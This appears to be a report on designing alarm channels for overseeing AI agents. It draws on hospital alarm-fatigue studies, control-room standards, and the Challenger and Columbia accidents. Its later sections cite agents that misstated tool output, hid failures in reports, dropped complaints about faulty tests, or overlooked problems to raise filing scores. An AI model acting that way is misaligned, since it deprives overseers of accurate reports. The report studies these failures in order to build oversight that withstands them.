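An alarm budget is the number of alarms a recipient can deal with properly in a day. It equals the time they can spare divided by the time each alarm takes. A director of the franchise who has an hour a day and needs 12 minutes per alarm has a budget of five. Dealing with all 1,002 would take 200 hours, or a full working day for 25 people.

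If 1.8 of the five alarms are true, 3.2 can be false. The false-alarm rate then has to be 3.2 ÷ 99,998, or about 0.00003, roughly 300 times lower than it was.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more dangerous runs. Many monitors give each run a suspicion score and sound an alarm when the score is high enough. Suppose the scores of harmless runs and of dangerous runs follow bell curves of the same width. For the monitor to flag 1 per cent of harmless runs and 90 per cent of dangerous ones, the threshold must be 2.3 standard deviations above the average harmless score, and the average dangerous score must be 3.6 above it. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.00003 means raising the threshold to 4.0, which is above the average dangerous score, so detection falls to about 35 per cent. The director then gets about four alarms a day and can read them all,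 but the monitor misses about two-thirds of dangerous runs.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a firm has to measure its own loss. It can estimate the false-alarm rate from a day or two of ordinary runs, almost all of which are harmless. The detection rate is much harder to measure. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a natural sample of 100 items contains two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The alternative is to collect many more defective items than would occur naturally and reweight the results.

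### Crying wolf in the laboratory and the hospital

Two teams of psychologists published laboratory tests of the "cry wolf" effect in 1995. Getty, Swets and colleagues studied how a warning's predictive value affected how quickly people responded. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that people tended to match their response rate to an alarm's reliability, answering about half the alarms when half were true. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) cite both experiments as evidence that people rapidly learn to ignore unreliable alarms or answer them more slowly.

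If the franchise's director matched responses in this way and one alarm in 557 were true, they would answer a true alarm about once every ten months. This extrapolates far beyond the laboratory result, but it shows why a monitor with a 90 per cent detection rate can be nearly useless to the person who receives its alarms.

Hospitals provide the largest body of evidence from real workplaces, because bedside monitors record their alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, collected every alarm from 461 adults in five intensive care units over 31 days. The total was 2,558,760, including silent on-screen messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Trained nurses examined 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. Even true alarms often needed no response.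 Of 168 that correctly identified a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 per cent marked episodes too short to treat.

Figures like these depend heavily on what researchers count as a useless alarm. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8 per cent of alarms were valid and another in which only 16.9 per cent were properly triggered. Researchers also disagree about what "alarm fatigue" means. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, found no universally accepted definition, and some of the publications it covered gave none. In this report, the term means that people respond more slowly and less often after receiving many false or unimportant alarms.

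Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to test whether exposure to useless alarms slows their responses. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9 per cent needed action in intensive care and 1.0 per cent on the general ward. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers counted the useless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

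| Useless alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response in intensive care | Estimated response on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, which weakens what looks like strong evidence of fatigue. A nurse whose patient keeps setting off alarms may simply be busier. On the ward, the median response after 80 or more useless alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than after fewer than 30. The ward estimate rose because a minority of responses took about an hour.

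A larger study by the same group, covering 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video, did not find the effect. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that exposure to useless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, but other factors did. Nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to others. They took 3.5 minutes if they had one patient and 10.6 if they had more than two. If a patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention, they responded in 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the researchers work, adds that nurses answered the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average.

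Nurses in that study seem to have decided how much attention to give an alarm based on what they knew about it and the patient, which often served the patients well. Nurses with at least a year's experience took 8.8 minutes to respond, compared with 4.4 minutes for newer nurses. The experienced nurses may have become better at recognising alarms that could wait, or years of useless alarms may have made them less attentive, but we cannot tell which from response times alone.

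Swedish data also show staff continuing to respond quickly to the most severe alarms when alarms are more frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than one second for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. Part of the difference comes from the equipment, since the less severe alarms fall silent by themselves if the patient's readings return to normal. Confirming an alarm also only requires pressing a button, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were true.

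The claim that people respond less to alarms they have learned to distrust is therefore well supported. The popular idea that each extra alarm weakens the response to all alarms has much weaker support, since the effect disappeared in the larger hospital study and was tiny for severe alarms in Sweden. A channel's reputation therefore probably matters more to its designer than the number of alarms. But a hospital monitor shows a nurse which patient and what kind of alarm it is, so the nurse can choose which alarms to answer. A bare algedonic signal carries no such information, so its recipient can only judge the channel as a whole.

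### Alarm limits in chemical plants and refineries

Each alarm in a control room used to need its own light and wiring on a panel, so adding one often meant giving up another. Digital control systems removed this constraint in the 1980s, and engineers began to set alarms on almost everything. In 1994 an explosion wrecked part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

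EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems from 1999, sets limits on the average number of alarms that one operator receives in normal running:

| Average rate | Judgement |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

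In ISA-18.2, an American standard first issued in 2009, the two lower rates are about 150 and 300 alarms a day. The standard defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends giving only about 5 per cent of alarms the highest priority. A nursing post that covered two of the beds Drew and colleagues studied would receive 374 audible alarms a day, which would make it overloaded by this standard.

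These limits, including the figure of 150 alarms a day, are sensible rules of thumb based on surveys of control rooms, data from operating companies and engineers' judgement of how long an operator needs to understand and deal with an alarm. They are not based on an experiment that found the rate at which operators begin to miss alarms.

Control-room limits would also allow far too many alarms for an algedonic channel. An operator's job is to watch the plant, whereas a director has other work and may need to make phone calls before deciding anything. The franchise should still set a limit per person, but base the number on how much time its recipient has.

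### People who take over from AI agents

In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested what happens when an algorithm transfers chats from an AI agent to people. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Randomly chosen workers supervised an agent that answered standard questions, while they continued to handle other customers themselves. The algorithm handed a chat to the worker when the request was beyond the agent's ability or the customer seemed frustrated, and workers could also step in unprompted. The researchers compared each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

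| Reason for the handover | Share of the agent's chats | Change in duration | Customers who had to come back | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm: frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker's own decision | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
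| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers rescued the chats where the agent had failed for technical reasons, though it took them longer. They did not rescue the chats with frustrated customers, where they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and tried less hard to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think the handover came too late. The algorithm reacted to frustration only after it had built up, and by then the worker may have felt that the chat was beyond saving. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement did so earlier and lost less.

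The experiment doesn't prove that lateness was the cause. It randomly assigned workers to supervise the agent, but it didn't randomize which chats the algorithm handed over, and a customer who is angry with a machine may be hard to win back at any stage. Still, the result suggests a risk in setting a high threshold for alarms. A monitor that waits for more evidence sends fewer false alarms, but its true alarms arrive later, and the recipient may put less effort into a case that looks lost.

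*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats the choice of what humans look at, when they cannot look at everything, as the central problem of overseeing many agents. Overseers must decide which agents deserve scrutiny and weigh the disruption of stopping an agent against the risk of letting it continue. Foster offers no data. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a medical system in which AI reviewers in three tiers pass difficult cases upwards and can ask for a human. When the AI reviewers were more than 90 per cent confident, they still asked for human review in some cases, mostly those they rated as high or critical risk. That is a better rule for an alarm than asking only when a model is unsure, because a model can be confidently wrong about something serious. In a supplementary study, adding clinicians' feedback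 raised the system's accuracy at sorting patients by urgency from 40 to 60 per cent.

### Cutting the number of alarms

The easiest remedy is to remove alarms that nobody would act on. The franchise can find them by asking what the recipient of each alarm would do. Some of the alarms that Drew and colleagues counted persisted because nobody had asked this question. The manufacturer's default for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to a beep, so patients with a lasting irregularity kept setting it off. The researchers recommend an alarm only when the condition starts and when it stops.

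Information that isn't needed immediately may still be useful later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes overseers who watch individual outputs as they appear from those who study patterns over days or weeks to redesign the system. An alarm removed from the director's channel can be included in the second group's weekly figures instead.

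In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2018), a trial at the same children's hospital, four wards chosen by coin toss used a daily staff meeting to discuss the patients with the most alarms, and four others carried on as before. The most common decision was to stop monitoring the patient altogether. Patients whose alarms were discussed had 97 fewer alarms a day afterwards than patients whose alarms were not, and the researchers traced no emergency to the changes. But each ward discussed fewer than one patient a day on average, too few to measurably change the total number of alarms per ward.

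*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review of nine studies, found that such measures reduced the burden of alarms and nurses' fatigue, but that researchers had rarely looked at what happened to patients.

Once the useless alarms are gone, the franchise can group duplicates. If a bank changes the format of its data, 300 agents may fail within a minute, and the director needs one alarm that gives the number of agents affected. Software can group alarms that share a cause, such as the same file or the same update. But an alarm about a theft during the format change could end up in the same group as the harmless failures. An alarm of a different type should therefore always open a new group, and a group that keeps growing should sound again.

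The remaining alarms need ranking by consequence, for example by multiplying the chance that an alarm is true by the harm if it is. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000, and a 50 per cent chance of losing $500 is one of $250, so the less certain alarm deserves attention first. The fast responses to lethal rhythms and to severe alarms in Sweden suggest that people respect such a ranking when it is done honestly. The ranking stops working if every team marks its own alarms as urgent, which is a reason to cap the share marked urgent, as ISA-18.2 does at 5 per cent.

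Some alarms will clear by themselves if the software waits before sounding them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87 per cent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that 67 per cent of lower-priority oxygen alarms resolved themselves, but the records did not show whether a nurse had turned up the oxygen. Before adding a delay, a firm should find out which of its alarms end because somebody responds to them. Like recovery times, delays are safe only for harms that build up slowly, and the frustrated customers at Alibaba show that waiting can also make the response worse.

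Finally, the franchise can reserve the top channel for a short list of conditions. If they are well chosen, dangerous runs will make up a larger share of the runs that can trigger an alarm. Suppose 400 of the 100,000 daily runs send money to a new account, and one of the two dangerous runs is among them. If the same monitor, with the same error rates, alerts the director only about those 400, it sends an average of 0.9 true alarms and 4 false ones a day. That fits the budget of five alarms a day without raising the threshold, and about 18 per cent of the alarms are true, a hundred times the original share. The other dangerous run never reaches the director by this route, so the team leaders' ordinary monitoring has to catch it. The director, rather than the engineer who configures the monitor, should therefore choose the conditions, because that choice determines which dangers the director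 is willing to hear about late.

### Adding a screener

If too many alarms remain, the franchise can have a person or an AI model check each one before it reaches the director. Suppose this screener removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the true ones. Of the original 1,000 false alarms, 10 get through, and of the 1.8 true ones, 1.62 do. The director then receives 11.6 alarms a day, of which 14 per cent are true.

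That is still more than twice the budget, but the franchise can combine the screener with a smaller change to the threshold. On the bell-curve assumption, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent lowers detection only from 90 to about 80 per cent. With two dangerous runs a day, or 730 a year, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Alarms a day | Share that are true | Dangerous runs a year that never reach the director |
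|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 1,002 | 0.18% | 73 |
| High threshold | 3.9 | 18% | about 475 |
| Original monitor and screener | 11.6 | 14% | 139 |
| Slightly higher threshold and screener | 4.5 | 33% | about 200 |

The last arrangement fits the budget and catches about twice as many dangerous runs as the high threshold alone. A screener can do this because it uses evidence that the monitor's score leaves out, such as the bank's own record of a payment. A screener that only reads the same log as the monitor would probably do little better than a higher threshold. The table assumes, a little optimistically, that the screener's error rates stay the same once the easiest false alarms are gone.

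The screener adds a gate to a channel that was meant to have none. With the original monitor, it stops 0.18 true alarms a day, or 66 a year. Kim and colleagues' system has the same weakness, because a higher tier of AI reviewers can reject a case and send it back down, and a human may then never see it.

A screener is worth using when the recipient would otherwise overlook more true alarms than the screener drops. If it drops one true alarm in ten and the director can deal with everything it lets through, it helps any director who would properly examine fewer than nine in ten of the unscreened alarms. In the franchise, where there is time for only five of 1,002 alarms, a screener is clearly worth using. The payroll bureau's two owners might get three alarms a week. A screener would save them half an hour but lose one true alarm in ten, so they should read every alarm themselves.

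A large firm could instead give more people the authority to act. Checking the 990 false alarms that the screener removes each day would take 198 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs $9,900 a day to save 0.18 true alarms, or $55,000 for each one saved. If a dangerous run does more damage than that, the firm may do better to employ 25 people who can each halt an agent without asking anyone. This holds only if they make fewer mistakes than the screener, which is doubtful for people who would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

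An average loss of 10 per cent can also hide the loss of every alarm of one kind. A screener that has never seen wages diverted through a refund might reject every alarm about refunds and still pass nine true alarms in ten overall. Having the director read one random rejected alarm each day would not reveal this, because only about one rejected alarm in 5,500 is true and the director would find one about every 15 years. Planted alarms with known answers would reveal the gap much sooner.

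Three precautions limit the damage a screener can do. Alarms about the gravest conditions, which are on a short list, should go straight to the director, with a copy to the screener. Any alarm the screener has not judged within a few minutes should go on to the director automatically, so that a backlog cannot block the channel. If the screener rejects several alarms about the same agent or account, those should go to the director together, because a screener that wrongly drops one true alarm in ten would drop three in a row only once in a thousand times, if its mistakes were unrelated. These calculations don't hold for a screener who would be held responsible for the fault and so has a reason to suppress the alarm.

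## Keeping the layers in between from blocking alarms

A manager who would be blamed for a fault has a reason to stop an alarm about it, but warnings also get lost when nobody wants to stop them. Suppose a payroll agent pays 14 people into accounts that are not on the client's list. The team leader's weekly summary gives each client one line, so it says only "14 payments under review", which is accurate but wouldn't prompt anyone to act right away. Alternatively, the team leader might describe the fault in full, but the operations manager, who has to tell the owners face to face, might call it "a data issue". The operations manager might also leave the fault out because they approved the update that caused it.

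A manager can filter a fault by condensing or softening the report of it, or suppress it by leaving it out on purpose. Beer argued for a second route mainly because reports get condensed. A longer report would reduce that problem, and fixed wording, such as a box to tick if money has gone to an unlisted account, makes softening harder. But an operations manager who controls the report could still hide the fault, so preventing suppression requires a route the manager does not control.

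### How losses multiply

If each of *n* layers passes a warning on intact with probability *p*, and the layers fail independently, the chance that it arrives is:

chance of arrival = *p*ⁿ

With four layers that each pass 70 per cent of warnings, 24 per cent arrive. Removing one layer raises that only to 34 per cent. To get 90 per cent of warnings through all four, each layer would have to pass more than 97 per cent, which is hard for busy people to do.

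Layers rarely fail independently, because managers in one firm tend to share deadlines, bonuses and beliefs about what is normal. If all four layers would stop the same 30 per cent of warnings, 70 per cent arrive, which is far more than if the layers failed independently. But the sender's main remedy, trying again, no longer helps. Someone who sends five separate warnings about a fault has a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one through when failures are independent, whereas layers that fail identically stop either all five or none.

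A mixed case is probably closer to real firms. Suppose two-thirds of warnings are routine, and each layer passes 95 per cent of them. The other third would embarrass somebody, and each layer passes only 20 per cent of those. Averaged over all warnings, a layer still passes 70 per cent. About 54 per cent of all warnings reach the owners, more than twice as many as with independent failures, but only one in 625 of the embarrassing warnings gets through. Owners who judged the hierarchy by the number of warnings they received would think it was working fairly well.

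### The objections before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening before the launch almost hour by hour.

NASA ran the shuttle through four levels. Contractors were at the bottom, including Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. Above them, project managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw individual parts of the shuttle. Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters and reported to Stanley Reinartz. Reinartz reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters.

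At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by telephone that cold weather might keep the O-rings from sealing. Reinartz's deputy thought they wanted a delay and advised him to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought the engineers had only raised some questions that needed looking into.

In a second call, at 8:45, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F (−3°C). Mulloy disputed the reasoning, and a senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled by it. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line but took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw nobody was listening. A Thiokol executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and at 11 p.m. the company recommended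 launching.

About half an hour later, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ships that were to recover the boosters from a rough sea, but did not mention the O-rings. Reinartz told the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level, and Mulloy said that the issue belonged at their own level and had been resolved there.

By then Thiokol's formal recommendation was to launch, so a manager who forwarded it would have told Aldrich only that Thiokol supported launching. Aldrich needed to know that Thiokol had recommended against launching earlier that evening and that its engineers still objected. An alarm should therefore be sent at the first objection. If the objector's employer later changes its mind, a second message can follow.

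The Commission thought it highly unlikely that officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Several of the officials said the same, but only after the accident had killed seven people. The evidence that they lacked the facts is stronger than the evidence of what they would have done, since Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

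A direct route did exist, since NASA had asked all parties to contact Aldrich or Moore with any objection to launching in that weather. Boisjoly testified that he had had his say and accepted management's right to decide. People are unlikely to use permission to bypass a manager if they think doing so is improper or believe the manager has already passed the message on.

Another warning lost its force as it was passed on the next morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad, and the president of its shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. One of them told the meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. Aldrich remembered this as Rockwell declining to give an unqualified go, and NASA's director of shuttle engineering heard no objection. The ice did not cause the accident,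 and the Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous. But nobody can soften a signal that has only two values. One commissioner pointed out that contractors at launch meetings are asked whether they are go or no-go, and cannot answer "maybe".

### The requests for pictures of Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after lift-off and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), staff then made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have tried to take:

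- On 17 January the head of the group that reviewed launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager.
- On 21 January a contractor's manager, whose staff were helping to analyse the strike, asked Lambert Austin, another shuttle manager.
- The same day Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team analysing the strike, e-mailed the manager of shuttle engineering in Houston.

Austin and Hale each approached the Defense Department about getting pictures. On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, about the request. Ham asked four managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She did not ask the team that was analysing the strike. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and its crew of seven died.

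By the time of the cancellation, the first request had already taken five days to reach the military, because Hale did not call until 22 January. NASA later calculated that a second shuttle might have rescued the crew if managers had established the damage before the seventh day of the flight, which was also 22 January. The delay had therefore used up most of the useful time before anyone refused a request.

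The cancellation also silenced the engineers. Rocha's team took it as the answer to its own request, although Ham had been responding partly to the earlier one. They learned that only a "mandatory" need would count, but when the Board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. Without the pictures, they could not prove that they needed them. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", showed it to a colleague and never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

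Rocha had already used a side route, sending his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's own managers. That weakened the request, because the managers took it as something the engineers would like to have but didn't need. A second route conveys urgency only if the people at the top have agreed beforehand to treat everything sent through it as urgent.

On 24 January the team's findings went up to Ham, and lost something at each step:

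| Stage | What was left of the warning |
|---|---|
| Team's briefing, 7 a.m. | Five damage scenarios, a sixth unfinished, great uncertainty about where the foam had hit, and a prediction tool used far outside its tested range |
| Spoken summary to Ham's meeting, 8 a.m. | No charts; possible serious tile damage and "a lot of uncertainty", but no burn-through expected |
| Ham's restatement | Tiles to repair after landing |
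| Official minutes | No mention of the strike |

Nobody in this sequence needed to lie, and part of the failure lay in the analysis that led the engineers themselves to conclude that the damage did not endanger the flight. The engineers had used software tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches to assess a piece about 400 times as large. They could truthfully have sent an alarm saying that they had no means of telling whether the wing was safe, though they would never have sent one saying that it had a hole in it. People should therefore be able to raise an alarm when they cannot check something vital, and no sender should have to prove that the danger is real. In both accidents managers expected engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, although the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

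NASA's safety staff were supposed to be an independent check. Two safety officials heard about the wish for pictures on 22 January, and neither acted on it. One of them, the agency's most senior safety official, deferred to the shuttle's managers. The Board found that the safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money and information, and that one official in Houston held four overlapping safety roles. The safety office was nominally a second route for alarms, but was likely to fail whenever the main one did.

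### How a warning comes to seem routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the Challenger disaster without assuming a cover-up. She argues that Marshall's managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that over the years they and the engineers had learned to accept damage to the O-rings. She calls this the normalization of deviance. Engineers find a sign of danger, study it and decide that the risk is acceptable. The shuttle returns safely, so the damage they accepted becomes the standard for judging the next case.

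The official evidence fits her account well. Aldrich went back through NASA's preflight reviews. An early one gave figures for the erosion of the O-rings, one in early 1985 only referred back to it, and later ones said only that there had been another instance and it was not a concern. Because the booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, it filed no anomaly reports with Aldrich's office. In July 1985 the erosion became serious enough for Mulloy to place a formal constraint on launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

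The same thing happened with foam. The shuttle's original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had struck the orbiter on most flights. After a large piece came off in October 2002, managers declined to class the loss as an anomaly, although they had classed every other known loss from that part of the tank as one. They asked for an explanation instead, and let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called Vaughan as a witness.

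The Presidential Commission was harsher, and saw a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. The two explanations are compatible, since people find it easier to contain a problem they have come to regard as normal. But Vaughan's is harder to design for, because an honest manager who sees nothing unusual will not raise an alarm, however easy that is.

The remedy is to tie the alarm to the original limit rather than to what people have got used to. If the payroll bureau's rule is that no sum may stay in the suspense account overnight, the owners should hear whenever somebody waives it. One waiver may be sensible, but by the sixth in a row the rule has in effect changed, and someone besides the person waiving it should know.

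### What a manager's silence is worth

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an owner, a supervisor and a worker to show when the supervisor will deliberately hide information. The worker's output depends on effort and on how easy the conditions are, but the owner sees only the output. Sometimes the supervisor obtains proof of the conditions and can hide it but not forge it. When conditions are easy, the worker wants the owner to think they are hard, so that a modest output looks like the result of hard work. The worker therefore offers the supervisor money or favours to report finding nothing.

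Suppose the leader of the bureau's invoice team would lose an $8,000 bonus if the owners saw certain evidence. The team leader would give the operations manager up to $8,000, perhaps in favours, to hide it from the owners. The owners can prevent the deal by paying the manager more than that for bringing them bad news, or by reducing the bonus so that the team leader has less to protect. Tirole shows that an owner can design contracts that prevent such deals, but only by rewarding the supervisor and weakening the worker's incentives.

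A second route to the owners makes the manager's silence less valuable, even if it sometimes fails. If there is a 75 per cent chance that a trigger or a clerk will get the same evidence to the owners, the manager's silence is worth at most $2,000 to the team leader, and the owners can outbid that for little money.

AI agents can end up in a similar position without agreeing to anything. If the bureau scores its tax agents and their supervisor agent on the number of returns they file, they all score higher when the supervisor overlooks a missing receipt.

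### The case for the chain of command

*Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) raises the most serious objection to letting people bypass their managers. Many firms insist that messages go through the chain of command, even though this loses information, and the paper argues that the rule leads managers to hire better staff. An able subordinate could replace the manager who hired them. If subordinates can talk directly to the owners, the owners may find out who is better at the job, so a manager who wants to keep the job will hire people who pose no threat. Requiring messages to go through the manager removes that fear.

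Say the operations manager can hire a strong candidate or a weak one. The strong one would add $2,000 a year to the manager's own bonus, and losing the job would cost the manager $50,000. The manager will hire the strong candidate only if:

added risk of replacement × $50,000 < $2,000

The added risk must therefore stay below 4 per cent. If staff can take any idea or complaint to the owners, a strong subordinate might raise it by 10 percentage points, so the manager hires the weak one. The open-door policy then leaves the firm with a weaker subordinate every day, whether or not there is ever an emergency.

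A narrow channel should avoid most of this problem. If it covers a few grave conditions and carries no explanation, owners who receive an alarm that money has gone to an unlisted account learn almost nothing about whether the clerk who sent it would make a better operations manager. If the manager receives a copy at the same time, the owners can also see how well the manager responds. The added risk might then be 1 per cent, which costs the manager $500, and the strong candidate gets the job. These figures are only illustrative. Friebel and Raith's theory gives no figure for how much risk such a channel would add, so a firm would have to watch whom its managers hire.

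The reply is weaker on three points. A channel for grave conditions can turn into a general complaints line if the owners reward people for using it, so the owners should send ordinary suggestions back to the manager. Managers may also start choosing competent people who are unlikely to speak up, and limiting what the channel carries would not prevent that. Finally, naming the sender in the manager's copy of an alarm invites retaliation. The manager needs to know what happened but usually not who reported it. If the alarm is about the manager's own conduct, the copy should wait until the owners have secured the evidence.

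Managers of AI agents face the same temptation when they choose a model. Some of the models that Gomez tested reported far more often than others, and a team leader who dislikes alarms could pick one that rarely reports and justify the choice by its price or speed. The owners should therefore help choose the model, and should see how often each candidate reports a known defect before anyone deploys it.

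### AI supervisors as filters

In many systems of AI agents, a supervising agent assigns the work, reads the results and writes a summary for a person or another agent. Some complaints are lost before the supervisor reads anything. In Gomez's experiment, at most 27 per cent of the complaints about faulty tests in agents' reasoning also appeared in their answers. If three supervising layers each passed on 70 per cent of the complaints they received, at most about 9 per cent of the original complaints would reach a person.

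Summaries tend to omit much the same information as they did at NASA. A tax agent might report that it balanced a client's accounts by posting $312 to the suspense account because it could not find two receipts. Its supervisor, writing about twelve clients, reports that all the accounts balance after one small adjustment. In the next summary, which covers forty clients, all the accounts balance, with no mention of the doubt or of the fact that nobody checked.

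*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research finding that when a system divides work among agents that plan, act and evaluate, their interaction can obscure critical information before any person sees a result. In other studies it cites, agents misstated what a tool had returned, left out information that another agent needed, or wrote reports that concealed failures. It is a position paper with little evidence of its own, so it shows that these losses occur but not how often. It also cites work in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. A person at the top may therefore recover no more of the missing information than the supervising agent does.

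A reviewing model may also accept a misleading account. The one that Greenblatt and the METR researchers used in the Hugging Face investigation tended to adopt the agents' point of view. This was only one model in one investigation, and it doesn't give an error rate. But that reviewer had the full transcripts and three experts checking its work, while a supervising agent that sees only the worker's own summary has much less information.

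It is safer to give the reviewer narrow questions and the original data. A reviewer can answer "Did any payment go to an account that is not on the list?" from the bank's records, regardless of what the worker wrote, whereas "Is this explanation convincing?" encourages the reviewer to follow the worker's reasoning.

If every layer runs on the same model, the layers will probably share blind spots, so if one layer discounts a warning, the next may too. Using different models should make their failures less alike. This helps when two different models read the same original record in parallel and either can raise the alarm. It does not help by itself in a chain, because every layer still has to pass the warning on.

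In the tiered medical system that Kim and colleagues built, any single agent in a tier can ask for a case to go up. This is sensible, since only one agent may have noticed the problem. But where the tiers confer, the upper one can still refuse, so the alarm depends on its agreement. For grave conditions, a firm should let any single agent send the alarm up and let the upper tier add a comment but not block it.

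Their tests also suggest putting the best models in the lower tiers. Removing the lowest tier harmed safety more than removing any other, and placing stronger models in the lower tiers improved results by more than 2 per cent over weaker arrangements. The tests used medical benchmarks, but the same probably holds elsewhere, because a later layer cannot restore what an earlier one left out. If a firm saves money with a weak model at the bottom and relies on a strong supervisor, the supervisor may never see the problems the weak model leaves out.

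### A path that nobody in between can block

The alarm needs its own technical path. At the payroll bureau, the reporting tool should send its message straight to the owners' phones through an account that team leaders and supervising agents can neither configure nor switch off. The message should not pass through the shared inbox, the scheduler or the software that writes the daily summary. The designer should also check how the message reaches the owners, since an assistant that sorts their messages is another layer. The money for the path should come from the owners' budget, because a check can be compromised when it depends on the programme it is checking, as happened with NASA's safety office.

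The system should write each alarm to a log before anyone else can act on it. Nobody can make a log physically impossible to change, but it is easy to make changes show. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry, a short code that changes completely if a single character of the text does, and includes the previous fingerprint in the calculation:

fingerprint of entry *n* = *F*(text of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

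If someone later changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, nor do those of later entries. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the bureau should send the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every day. The auditor does not need to see any client's data for this.

The log should keep the sender's original words and record later changes as new entries. If a team leader persuades an agent or a clerk to withdraw an alarm, the owners still receive it, together with the withdrawal and the name of whoever asked for it. On the night before Challenger's launch, such a log would have shown a recommendation against launching, a half-hour break and then the opposite recommendation, which would have been reason enough to ask questions.

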